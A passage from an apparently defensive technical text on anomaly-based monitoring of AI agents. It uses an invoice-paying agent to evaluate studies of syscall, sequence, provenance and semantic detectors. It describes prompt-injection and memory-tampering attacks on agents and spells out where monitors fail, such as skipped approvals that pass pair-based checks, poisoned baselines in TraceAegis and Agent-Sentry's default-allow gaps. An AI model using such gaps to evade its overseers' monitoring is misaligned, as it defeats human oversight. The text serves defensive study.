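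The monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three tasks and by 4.9% on the worst of them. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy, but their test had too few runs to detect a small one.

### What operating-system records add

A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system's core, the kernel. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of system calls helps detect attacks. Most of the team works at Amazon Web Services, which sells agent infrastructure.

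They collected 4,047 sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, some ordinary and some with staged attacks. They gave ten detectors the application records (the tools on offer, the user's request and the transcript), the system calls, or both. The table shows the ten detectors' average AUROC for four types of attack. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
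|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planted text in retrieved material misleads the agent | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| An injected instruction runs a shell command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| An attack manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Application records were almost useless for detecting the secret copying, because neither the reading nor the copying appeared in the transcript. System call records were less useful for detecting the planted text, which changes what the agent writes but has no distinctive effect on the computer.

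The detectors in the table had seen examples of every attack type. King and colleagues also tested them on attack families absent from their training data. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both records combined. For example, XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, scored 0.85 with both and 0.75 with system calls alone. The highest score was 0.92, from a language model trained only on system calls. The default rules of Falco, a widely used monitoring program for servers, scored 0.57.

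These detectors learned from labelled attacks, whereas a baseline has only the agent's past behaviour. The study therefore shows that system calls contain useful evidence, but not how well a baseline built from the agent's own history would use it. In the most informative measurements, the typical harmful session looked much like the typical harmless one, and the two groups differed in their extreme values. A baseline that stores only averages would miss this difference.

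System calls also reflect the software around the model. When King and colleagues applied four of their detectors to a different agent, one detector's score fell to 0.66. It relied on the number of temporary files, which the original agent's software created in every session, but the new agent created none in 57% of its sessions. An update to the invoice agent's software could disrupt its baseline in the same way, which is another reason to include the software version in the configuration record.

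The company also has to know which agent caused each system call. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment, and gave each container its own recorder. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events was in the wrong session's log. This method does not cover agents that run inside desktop applications or share a server without isolation, so mistakes like the one in Canale and Soulis's test remain possible for those agents.

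For the invoice agent, the gateway should supply most of the baseline, because it records payees and amounts that the operating system cannot read. A record of new programs and connections on the agent's server would show whether anything bypasses the gateway. If the company later lets the agent run scripts, it should start recording system calls before the first script runs, because it cannot reconstruct them afterwards.

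## Comparing rates and call sequences with the agent's past

The simplest detector compares how often an agent does something now with how often it did so before. Suppose the invoice company has grown and its agent now reads an average of 40 invoices an hour. The hourly count varies, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 8. The detector turns each new count into a standard score:

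z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new count, μ is the past mean and σ is the past standard deviation. An hour with 48 reads scores (48 − 40) / 8 = 1, and an hour with 28 reads scores −1.5. The detector raises an alarm if the score is further from zero than a threshold, often 2 or 3.

The threshold determines how many harmless hours cause an alarm. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about 5% of harmless hours score beyond 2 and about 0.3% score beyond 3. For an agent that works 40 hours a week, a threshold of 2 would cause about two false alarms a week, and a threshold of 3 about one every two months. Real counts often have more extreme values than the normal distribution predicts, so the company should expect more false alarms than this.

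### A harmless peak at month end

On the last working day of the month, many suppliers send their invoices at once and the agent reads 120 in an hour. The score is (120 − 40) / 8 = 10, which ordinary variation would almost never produce, but the cause is harmless. The score would also be 10 if the agent read its usual 40 invoices and an injected instruction made it read 80 old ones to copy them.

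Adding the month-end hours to the company's baseline makes the detector worse. Suppose a month has 160 working hours, eight of them on the last day, and those eight average 120 reads with a standard deviation of 15. The mean for the whole month is then 44 and the standard deviation is about 19. The month-end peak still causes an alarm, but an ordinary hour with twice the usual number of reads no longer does.

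The company should instead compare month-end hours only with earlier month-end hours. The table gives the scores under all three baselines.

| Hour | Reads | Ordinary hours only | All hours together | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 80 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Month end | 120 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Month end | 40 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −5.3 |

With separate baselines, the peak no longer causes an alarm, but the doubled count on an ordinary day still does. The last row now causes an alarm too, because forty reads are far too few for month end. This could mean that invoices are not reaching the agent.

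However, month-end data accumulate slowly. The company collects about 150 ordinary hours a month but only one month-end day. The eight hours of that day provide little more information than a single observation, because a busy day is usually busy throughout. With three independent observations from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. With twelve, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. Learning the pattern for quarter ends would take three times as long as for month ends.

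Standard monitoring software may not use enough past data to learn an agent's monthly patterns. AWS recommends anomaly detection in CloudWatch, its monitoring service, for agents. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the service learns hourly, daily and weekly patterns from up to two weeks of data. It could learn that Mondays are busy, but not that month ends are, because two weeks of data do not reach back to the previous month end. The operator can exclude a month end from the training data so that it doesn't distort the baseline, but the next one would still look unusual.

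The company can avoid most of this problem by dividing reads by incoming invoices, just as it compares payments with incoming invoices. CloudWatch can apply anomaly detection to this ratio. The ratio also works at quarter end or when a new supplier sends a backlog, even if there is no history of such events. The company has to count incoming invoices independently of the agent, and the ratio doesn't protect against someone who floods the company with false invoices.

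### Short sequences of calls

Counts ignore the order of an agent's actions. If the invoice agent skips one approval, the hourly number of calls hardly changes. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed a detector for unusual order. They recorded the system calls of Unix programs that run with wide permissions, such as the mail program sendmail. A whole run of such a program is likely to be unique, but short stretches of calls repeat. The detector stores the short patterns that occur in normal operation, then looks for patterns it has not stored.

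Forrest and colleagues built a separate database for each program. They expected each site to need its own too, because the software version, the settings and the way people use the program affect the patterns. Their method is an early example of comparing a program with its own past behavior.

The database for sendmail came from 112 messages written to cover as many normal variations as possible, including forwarded and bounced mail. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the database had only about 1,500 entries. In a run of 10,000 calls, almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000. The small size of the database suggested that sendmail's normal behaviour was regular enough for unusual patterns to stand out.

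With the same window, other programs differed from the sendmail database in roughly 5% to 32% of comparisons. Successful break-ins differed from the normal database of the program they attacked in 0.3% to 4.2%. Sendmail's normal runs differed in none, but Forrest and colleagues had added every mismatch from normal messages to the database, so this result does not give a false-positive rate for a working mail server. They also set no alarm threshold and warned that normal variations missing from the database would cause false alarms.

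### A skipped approval and a harmless reordering

The same method works on tool calls. Suppose every past run of the invoice agent had the usual four steps in the usual order. With a window of three calls, the database contains two sequences:

- `fetch_invoice`, `match_order`, `request_approval`
- `match_order`, `request_approval`, `schedule_payment`

The agent then runs twice more. In the first run, it skips the approval. In the second, it asks for approval before matching the order, but both checks succeed before any money moves.

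| New run | Three-call sequences in the run | Not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, match, pay | fetch–match–pay | 1 of 1 |
| Fetch, approve, match, pay | fetch–approve–match; approve–match–pay | 2 of 2 |

The detector flags both runs, and the harmless one contains more new sequences. This number therefore measures how unfamiliar the order of calls is, not how dangerous. The Dogwood rule that requires approval before each payment would handle both runs correctly, but only if someone has written it.

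If the company accepts the reordering, it can add the two sequences to the database and the alarm will not recur. Four tools allow only 4³ = 64 possible three-call sequences, so the agent will soon produce most of the harmless ones. Forty tools allow 64,000, and new harmless sequences may keep appearing for a long time.

The method also suits agents less well than it suited sendmail. Forrest and colleagues expected short patterns to be stable because a program's code rarely changes and makes its system calls at fixed places, but in an agent, the model chooses the next tool call during the run. Learned detectors that read the raw sequence of system calls have also done poorly on agents. King and colleagues tried several, which performed worse than detectors that used summary features such as counts and rates.

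Another important gap is that the method ignores the arguments of each call. If a false invoice leads the agent to fetch the invoice, match it, get approval and pay the wrong account, every call sequence is already in the database, so the method doesn't flag the payment.

### Whole sequences, pairs and broader categories

The 1996 detector stored pairs of calls, recording which calls had followed each call one position later, two positions later and so on. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) switched to storing whole sequences in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, and most later researchers did the same.

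Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, found that the choice between the two methods has a large effect on false alarms. They compared the methods on records of named, a program that looks up internet addresses. The detectors learned from 21 days of normal activity and then processed another 12.

| Window length | False alarms a day with pairs | False alarms a day with whole sequences |
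|---|---|---|
| 6 calls | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 calls | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 16 calls | 2.65 | 135.35 |

Pairs cause fewer false alarms because the detector also accepts new sequences made up of familiar pairs. Longer windows increase false alarms for both methods, since a longer sequence is less likely to have occurred before.

Accepting new combinations can also hide an attack. Suppose the invoice agent's history contains three kinds of harmless run:

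- **Usual order:** fetch, match, approve, pay.
- **Approval first:** fetch, approve, match, pay.
- **Utility bill without a purchase order:** fetch, approve, pay.

All of these runs include an approval. If the agent now fetches an invoice, matches it and pays without approval, a detector that stores whole sequences flags the run because fetch–match–pay is new. A detector that stores pairs doesn't flag it, because every pair has occurred in earlier runs. Matching came directly after fetching in the usual order, paying came directly after matching in the runs with approval first, and paying came two steps after fetching in the runs for utility bills.

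The advantage of pairs was much smaller in records of the printing program lpr. With a window of six calls, both methods had almost the same false-positive rate. Inoue and Somayaji attribute this to the lpr records, which came from many machines and included less training data than the others. A company that combines the histories of many agents should therefore expect more variety as well as more data.

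Grouping similar calls also reduces the number of unfamiliar sequences. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) classifies each step of an agent's work as one of four types, written E, P, V and X. Reading something new is X, checking earlier work is V, and planning is P. Most other calls, including those that change something, are E. An agent that reads a directory, reads a file, writes a correction and runs the tests produces the sequence X-X-E-V.

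These types would be too broad for the invoice agent. Fetching and matching would probably both count as X, while requesting approval and paying would both count as E. A usual run would be X-X-E-E. A run without approval would be X-X-E, which contains no new three-call sequence, so it would cause no alarm. The harmless reordering would be X-E-X-E and would still cause one. The company would have to keep approvals and payments as separate types to detect a missing approval.

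### An experiment with pooled and per-workload baselines

Designers of a detector also have to choose whose past behavior to compare the agent with. A pooled baseline has more data, but a narrower one should match the agent's work more closely. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the narrower baseline helps.

Chen and colleagues studied an agent that runs on its user's computer and keeps its memory, instructions and settings in files that influence its later behaviour. The agent has to change some of these files as part of its normal work, so a harmful change can come from the same program, with the same permissions, as a legitimate one. The researchers tested whether records from the operating system were enough to tell the two apart.

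The agent worked on four kinds of task, or workloads. Clean runs, which had no attack, were used either to train the detectors or to measure false alarms.

| Workload | Clean training runs | Held-out clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45 | 15 |
| Knowledge work | 45 | 15 |
| Operations | 51 | 15 |
| General assistance | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 176 | 60 |

The 60 held-out runs came from 20 scenarios that did not appear in the training data, with three runs per scenario. The agent changed its own files in 32 of these runs. Chen and colleagues also collected 55 attack runs.

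Two of their detectors extend the standard score. For each kind of file and operation, the detector learns the usual change in file size and the usual time between writes. It then scores every new write:

score = max( |s − μₛ| / σₛ , |t − μₜ| / σₜ )

In these formulas, s is the change in size in bytes and t is the logarithm of the time since the last write of the same kind. Each μ is a mean and each σ a standard deviation, both from the clean training runs. The detector takes the larger of the two scores for each write and flags the whole run if any write's score is 2 or more.

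Suppose the agent's memory file usually grows by 200 bytes, with a standard deviation of 50. A write that adds 320 bytes has a size score of (320 − 200) / 50 = 2.4. If the timing score is only 0.5, the combined score is still 2.4, and the detector flags the run.

The detector uses a standard deviation of at least 10% of the mean size, or 1 byte if that is larger. Without this minimum, if every past write had added exactly 200 bytes, the standard deviation would be zero and a write of 201 bytes would get an infinite score. A write still gets an infinite score if the training data contain no example of that operation on that kind of file.

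A threshold of 2 is fairly low for a rule that flags a run based on its highest score. If the two measures were independent and normally distributed, a harmless run with three scored writes would have a 24% chance of at least one score beyond 2.

The first version of the detector used one baseline pooled from all 176 training runs, and the second used a separate baseline for each workload. Chen and colleagues compared both with seven other methods. The last two columns divide the clean runs by whether the agent changed its own files.

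| Detector | Attacks it could evaluate, of 55 | Attacks flagged | Clean runs flagged | Flagged when own files changed | Flagged when own files did not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which checks files for changes | 55 | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 32 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Falco, with rules for changes to these files | 55 | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 21 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| STIDE, which looks for new call sequences | 55 | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 32 of 32 | 26 of 28 |
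| UNICORN, which compares provenance graphs | 41 | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 27 of 27 | 8 of 20 |
| Size and timing, pooled baseline | 23 | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Size and timing, per-workload baselines | 23 | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Logistic regression | 23 | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| CART, a decision tree | 23 | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
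| FIGS, a sum of small decision trees | 23 | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |

No detector combined broad coverage with few false alarms. AIDE found nearly all the attacks, but because it detects any change to the files it monitors, it also flagged every clean run in which the agent changed its own files. The last three detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as clean runs, so they are not baselines in the usual sense. The two decision-tree methods raised the fewest false alarms but found fewer of the attacks they could evaluate.

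STIDE is a later version of the Forrest group's method. It flags a run if certain core programs make even one sequence of six system calls that is not in the training data. It found all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of the 60 clean runs, because harmless runs also contained new sequences. Changes to the agent's own files cannot explain these false alarms, because STIDE flagged 26 of the 28 runs without any such changes.

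Raising an alarm for a single new sequence is a very strict rule. Forrest and colleagues had measured the share of mismatches and expected a working system to need a threshold. A higher threshold might have reduced STIDE's false alarms but also missed some attacks. STIDE also used a separate history for each workload. Chen and colleagues did not report a pooled version, so the results do not show how many of its false alarms came from the smaller histories.

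### How much the narrower baseline helped

The detector found one more attack and flagged three fewer clean runs with per-workload baselines than with the pooled baseline. Its detection rate rose from 83% to 87% of the attacks it could evaluate, and its false-positive rate fell from 17% to 12%.

Both false-positive rates make the detector look better than it is, because they include 28 clean runs that it could not have flagged. It scores only changes to the agent's own files, and those runs had none. Among the other 32 clean runs, the false-positive rate was 31% with the pooled baseline and 22% with the narrower ones. If an agent updated its memory in every run, more than one harmless run in five might cause an alarm even with the narrower baselines.

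The detection rates leave out the 32 attacks that the detector could not evaluate because their records contained no write with a usable change in size. Chen and colleagues report these attacks as uncovered rather than as wrong decisions, but anyone relying on the detector would get no alarm for them. The per-workload version flagged 20 of all 55 attacks, or 36%.

The difference between the two versions may also be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the false-positive rate overlap heavily, running from 5% to 31.7% for the pooled baseline and from 0% to 26.7% for the narrower ones. Each clean scenario ran three times, so the entire reduction of three false alarms could have come from one scenario. Chen and colleagues call the improvement modest, and the results do not support a stronger claim.

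### Why dividing the history can raise false alarms

A pooled baseline can hide a harmful change when workloads differ. Suppose the agent usually adds 100 bytes to its memory during knowledge work and 1,000 bytes during operations work, with a standard deviation of 50 in each. If the history contains equal numbers of both, the pooled mean is 550 and the pooled standard deviation is about 450. An addition of 1,000 bytes during knowledge work is then only about 1 standard deviation above the pooled mean, although it is 18 standard deviations above the mean for knowledge work alone.

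But dividing the history also leaves less data for each baseline. Chen and colleagues warn that this can fragment the clean data and raise false alarms. Rare events are the clearest case. If the agent changes a certain settings file in 2% of harmless runs, whatever the workload, the chance that 176 training runs include no such change is 0.98¹⁷⁶, or about 3%. For the 35 general assistance runs alone, the chance is 49%. If the training data include no such change, the first harmless one gets an infinite score.

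Small histories also produce unreliable standard deviations. If a workload's few recorded writes happen to be similar in size, its standard deviation is too small and ordinary writes score too high. The coding workload is especially prone to this because the agent changed its own files in only about nine of the 60 coding runs, including the held-out ones. The number of training runs can therefore overstate how much data a baseline has to learn from. In this experiment, the better match apparently made up for the smaller histories, but that could easily change with other tasks or fewer runs.

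### A workload is not an individual agent

The per-workload baselines are only a stand-in for own-history baselines. Chen and colleagues ran the same basic agent program on four kinds of work and did not compare agents with different instructions, tools and users. They chose the four workloads for contrast and do not present them as a representative sample of how people use agents.

An individual agent's history can be narrower or broader than a workload. A "finance" baseline shared by the invoice agent and the refund agent would hide an unknown payee, just as a shared credential does. But if the invoice agent starts answering suppliers' emails, its own history covers two kinds of work and may need dividing by task. The experiment supports trying narrower baselines, but it does not show how much the invoice company would gain from them.

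A narrower baseline also does not help when a harmful action and a harmless one give the detector the same input, because it must then give them the same score, however much history it has. Chen and colleagues make this point formally. A detector that records only the tool and the time cannot distinguish a payment to Halden Paper from a payment to a thief. Recording the payee would distinguish those two, but it would not distinguish a genuine $1,840 payment to Halden Paper from one prompted by a false invoice, because the payee and the amount are the same. For that, the detector would need information about the task or about where the agent got the values it used.

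## Comparing the structure and content of whole runs with past runs

A detector that compares only the order of calls flags harmless reorderings and misses harmful arguments in familiar sequences. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both problems with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch them in either order. But if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it may make the same calls in the same order as it does for a patient with earache.

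A detector that also reads the arguments and results can accept the reordering and flag the wrong department. To do this, it has to learn which steps belong together and which values make sense in them.

### How TraceAegis describes normal runs

TraceAegis, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, needs only what a gateway can record: each tool's input and output, and the order of the calls. It doesn't need the agent's instructions or the model's reasoning. It builds its baseline from an agent's normal runs in three steps:

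1. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool has appeared in any run, and adjusts the levels until they fit every run. Tools that appear in either order end up on the same level. In the clinic, the tool that lists symptom keywords is on level 1, the tool that recommends departments is on level 2, and the departments are on level 3.
2. It splits each run into execution units, with at most one tool from each level. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, keywords–recommendation–orthopaedics and keywords–recommendation–psychiatry. The order of the two departments no longer matters.
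3. A language model writes down the conditions under which the agent acted in each unit, such as knee pain before a referral to orthopaedics. It then merges similar units, so that the finished rule might allow orthopaedics for knee pain or arm pain.

TraceAegis first runs a structural check, looking up each unit of a new run in the baseline. If any unit is not in the baseline, it flags the run. Otherwise it runs a semantic check, using a language model to compare the conditions in the new run with the stored ones.

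The semantic check is lenient. Each call has a set of conditions, and two sets match if at least one item in the first resembles an item in the second. A $60,000 payment to Halden Paper might therefore pass because the payee is familiar, even though the amount is unfamiliar.

### Tests of TraceAegis

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours for each. Half of the abnormal behaviours used an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the rest used a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

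The paper's introduction reports an F1 of 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement. The detailed results reverse these figures and show that performance depends on the language model. The table gives the F1 for three of the five models, each judging the runs first on its own and then with TraceAegis.

| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, model alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
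|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

The paper gives no false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis must have flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs in the clinic (3%) and 21 of 300 in procurement (7%). If the invoice agent processes 20 invoices a day, a 7% rate would cause seven false alarms in a five-day week.

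In procurement, the DeepSeek-V3 version caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences but missed 20 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content. In the clinic, it missed only two familiar sequences with wrong content. A language model has probably learned from its training that back pain is not a matter for psychiatry, but a company's purchasing procedures are harder to infer. DeepSeek-V3 alone also caught more of the clinic's wrong referrals (113 of 150) than of the wrong purchase requests (84 of 150). The invoice agent resembles the procurement case, because a model's general knowledge doesn't include Halden Paper's real bank account.

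Most of the benefit came from the levels and units. Removing them lowered the clinic F1 with DeepSeek-V3 from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the stored conditions lowered it to 0.908. When the language model had to summarise whole runs that mixed several departments, it wrote muddled rules and sometimes left a department out.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent normally verifies its findings by running code before it writes a report. In one staged attack, a hidden payload in a public repository's configuration file made the agent write the report first. In the other, the attacker replaced an ordinary link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3%. This shows that the method can work on a production system's logs, but the paper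 gives no figures for false alarms or normal runs in this test, and the alterations came from only two kinds of attack.

### How one new run can loosen the baseline

Liu and colleagues state as a rule that new data can reveal or confirm relations between tools but can never invalidate one that TraceAegis has already learned. This helps with rare events, because a harmless sequence that occurs once a year doesn't expire, but it also keeps any relation learned from a harmful run in the baseline.

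Taken literally, the rule doesn't hold for the published algorithm. Suppose every past run of the invoice agent used its four tools in the usual order, which puts them on four levels. The agent then asks for approval before it matches an order, and someone accepts that run as normal. Matching and approval now share a level, so approval is no longer one level after matching. However, new runs can only lower a tool's level number, never raise it.

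| Tool | Usual runs only | After one run with approval first | After one run that starts with a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_invoice` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `match_order` | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `request_approval` | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `schedule_payment` | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The harmless reordering in the third column creates a security gap. TraceAegis now splits a usual run into fetch–match–pay and fetch–approve–pay. If the agent later pays without approval, its run is the single unit fetch–match–pay, which is already in the baseline, so the structural check accepts it. The semantic check also accepts it, because the conditions for that unit come from calls that don't include an approval.

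The gap arises because TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as independent. This works for hospital departments, since a visit to orthopaedics doesn't depend on a visit to psychiatry. But a payment depends on both the matching and the approval. The Dogwood rule that requires an approval before each payment would still block this payment.

The last column shows a worse case, in which a hijacked run that starts with `schedule_payment` gets into the baseline. All four tools move to level 1 and every unit is a single call, so any sequence of the four tools passes the structural check. Adding more normal runs can't restore the levels. The company would have to find the bad run, remove it and rebuild the baseline from the remaining traces, so it should keep the original traces as well as the finished baseline.

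The stored conditions are less permanent than the levels. Liu and colleagues instruct the language model to keep conditions that appear in most instances and drop outliers. This may remove the effect of a single bad run, but it may also remove the conditions for the annual insurance premium. The structural check would then accept the payment, while the semantic check would flag it.

### Agent-Sentry and the origin of each value

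A familiar payee can still be the wrong one for a particular task, so *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records where the agent got each argument. Its provenance graph links an argument either to the user's request or to the earlier tool call that supplied it. Someone also has to classify each tool that supplies data as untrusted if outsiders can write what it returns, and as trusted otherwise. For the invoice agent, `fetch_invoice` would be untrusted because suppliers write the invoices, while a lookup in the company's own supplier directory would be trusted.

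Attackers can word an injected instruction in countless ways, but the harmful action normally uses at least one value from an untrusted source. Agent-Sentry looks for that pattern whenever the agent is about to do something with an outside effect, such as sending an email or making a payment. It has three layers:

1. A classifier labels the call "allow", "block" or "ambiguous". One version uses XGBoost with 17 features, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted tools. The other combines eleven hand-written detectors. For example, one of them checks whether the agent has ever made the current call directly after the previous one in a harmless run.
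2. If the call is ambiguous, a program compares sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, with a list of values from past harmless runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
3. If the call is still undecided, a language model acts as judge. It sees the user's request, the call, the origin of each argument and short extracts from the untrusted material. It should allow values from ordinary descriptive text and block values from passages that give the agent instructions.

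(Read literally, the published formula for the second layer would accept a value that meets either condition. The worked example in the paper requires both.)

Suppose Dana asks the invoice agent to process invoice 2291. The payee comes from the invoice, so the classifier may well classify the payment as ambiguous. Because the invoice is an untrusted source, the list can't settle the matter even if it includes Halden Paper, and the judge has to decide. If the invoice contains a note with an instruction to use a different account, the judge should block the payment. But if a dishonest supplier prints a false account number in the normal field, there is no suspicious instruction for the judge to detect. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge this weakness, with a fake invoice as their example.

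The record of origins is also less reliable than a gateway's log, because the agent's own model records the source of each argument. A misled model could wrongly list Dana as the source of an account number. Agent-Sentry catches some of these errors by searching the user's request and earlier tool results for the value. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce the system's reliance on the model but don't eliminate it.

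### What lies behind the 94.3% and 95.1%

According to the paper's abstract, Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of harmless runs on the tasks from AgentDojo and a similar collection, AgentDyn. These results come from the version with hand-written detectors, which was fitted and tested on the same runs. The table compares them with results on runs not used for fitting. "New tasks" in the table are a larger collection that Sequeira and Iqbal generated with a language model.

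| Tested on | Fitted on | Classifier | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | the same runs | detectors | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | other runs from these collections | detectors | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | other runs from these collections, plus a tenth of the new tasks | XGBoost | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | the new tasks only | detectors | 79.1% | 95.0% |
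| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | the new tasks only | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| New tasks | other new tasks | detectors | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| New tasks | other new tasks | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |

Sequeira and Iqbal justify the first row by pointing out that the written policies they compare with Agent-Sentry also take the whole benchmark into account. The second row is more informative for an operator who wants to know how the system will treat future runs. In that row, Agent-Sentry blocked about one harmless run in eight, compared with one in twenty in the first.

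The figure for harmless runs also varies within the paper. The introduction and a breakdown by agent give 95.4% instead of 95.1%, and the seven agents in that breakdown average 96.2%. These differences are small compared with the drop to 87.1% on held-out runs.

The invoice company should also expect results closer to those for AgentDojo and AgentDyn than to those for the new tasks. In the new tasks, users more often state sensitive values themselves, such as the recipient's account number, which Sequeira and Iqbal consider more realistic. But Dana gives only an invoice number, so the agent has to take the payee and the amount from a document that an outsider wrote. Many AgentDojo tasks work the same way, and in those tasks harmless and injected values are hardest for the classifier to tell apart.

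The judge did surprisingly well without the other two layers. On the new tasks, it allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks with a carefully tuned prompt, but only 82.0% and 75.5% with a basic one. The full system depends less on the prompt because XGBoost sends only 3.1% of decisions to the judge. The full system also reduces the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. The version with hand-written detectors sends 31% of decisions to the judge, so it keeps more of the judge's weaknesses.

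### How much Agent-Sentry learns from attacks

Agent-Sentry learns from attacks as well as harmless runs, although Sequeira and Iqbal describe it as learning a bound on harmless behaviour from earlier legitimate runs. Their description fits the list in the second layer, which contains only values from harmless runs. The first layer has two versions, and both also learn from attacks. One trains XGBoost on calls labelled harmless or malicious. The other searches for combinations of warnings that occurred in malicious calls and never in harmless ones. The judge's prompt also includes an example of an attack.

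The test results apply mainly to familiar attacks. The existing benchmarks contain 63 injection tasks, each with a goal for the attacker, and Sequeira and Iqbal reused these with their new user tasks. When they divided the runs into training and test sets, they kept different wordings of the same user task together, but they don't describe doing the same for attack goals. A detector could therefore be trained on an injection that redirects a payment and then be tested on the same injection in a different user task.

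Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks when tested on new wordings in three styles of injected text. This supports the paper's claim that the origin of a value matters more than the words around it, but an attack with a different goal could leave a different pattern.

The version with hand-written detectors also allows calls by default instead of denying them. Its first layer allows any call that doesn't match a known combination of at least two detectors. A call that sets off only one warning can therefore pass without reaching the list or the judge, and so can an attack that sets off two warnings never seen together before.

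### Written policies and learned bounds

Sequeira and Iqbal criticise written policies as rigid and laborious, because someone has to write one for each agent and revise it when the tools change. They compared Agent-Sentry with Progent and CaMeL, a system that derives a plan from the user's request and lets the agent do only what the plan allows. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs. Progent blocked 88.4% of attacks and allowed 93.7% of harmless runs. On the new tasks, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

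Progent's figure was low partly because one email address was the correct recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A fixed list must either include the address and allow the attack or omit it and block legitimate email. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the cases by checking where the address came from and what the user asked for. But Sequeira and Iqbal gave Progent one fixed policy for each agent. They did not test the version that writes and updates a policy for each task, which might also have distinguished the cases.

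The company's written $5,000 limit stops every larger payment that goes through the gateway, however closely the run resembles past runs. A high block rate does not guarantee this. Agent-Sentry leaves amounts off its list of trusted values because they change too often, and none of its layers sets a maximum. Rashidi reports on Open Agent Passport, which checks a policy before every tool call. With a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming nobody had compromised the enforcement system.

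A learned detector is still useful for misuse that the policy's author did not foresee, but Agent-Sentry requires some manual work. Sequeira and Iqbal had to classify the tools, choose 21 sensitive argument names and write the eleven detectors.

### Metadata, content and shared tasks

TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry both need the content of tool calls, which may include private information such as salaries or medical details, so a company might prefer to keep only metadata. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much worse a detector performs with only metadata. The metadata were the tool's name, a code computed from the arguments, and the length of the response. The content was the text of the arguments and responses, which a language model converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.

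The main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks. Zavrak used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones to train and test several detectors. The table gives the AUROC for one type of neural network. The first column of results is for tests using only tasks absent from the training data. The second is for tests where Zavrak divided the sessions at random, so the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data.

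| Information | Test on new tasks | Test on shared tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

Sharing tasks raised the metadata result by 26 percentage points. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn what sessions of a particular task look like without learning what an attack looks like. Recognizing those sessions does not help it on new tasks. The metadata result for new tasks is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three repetitions.

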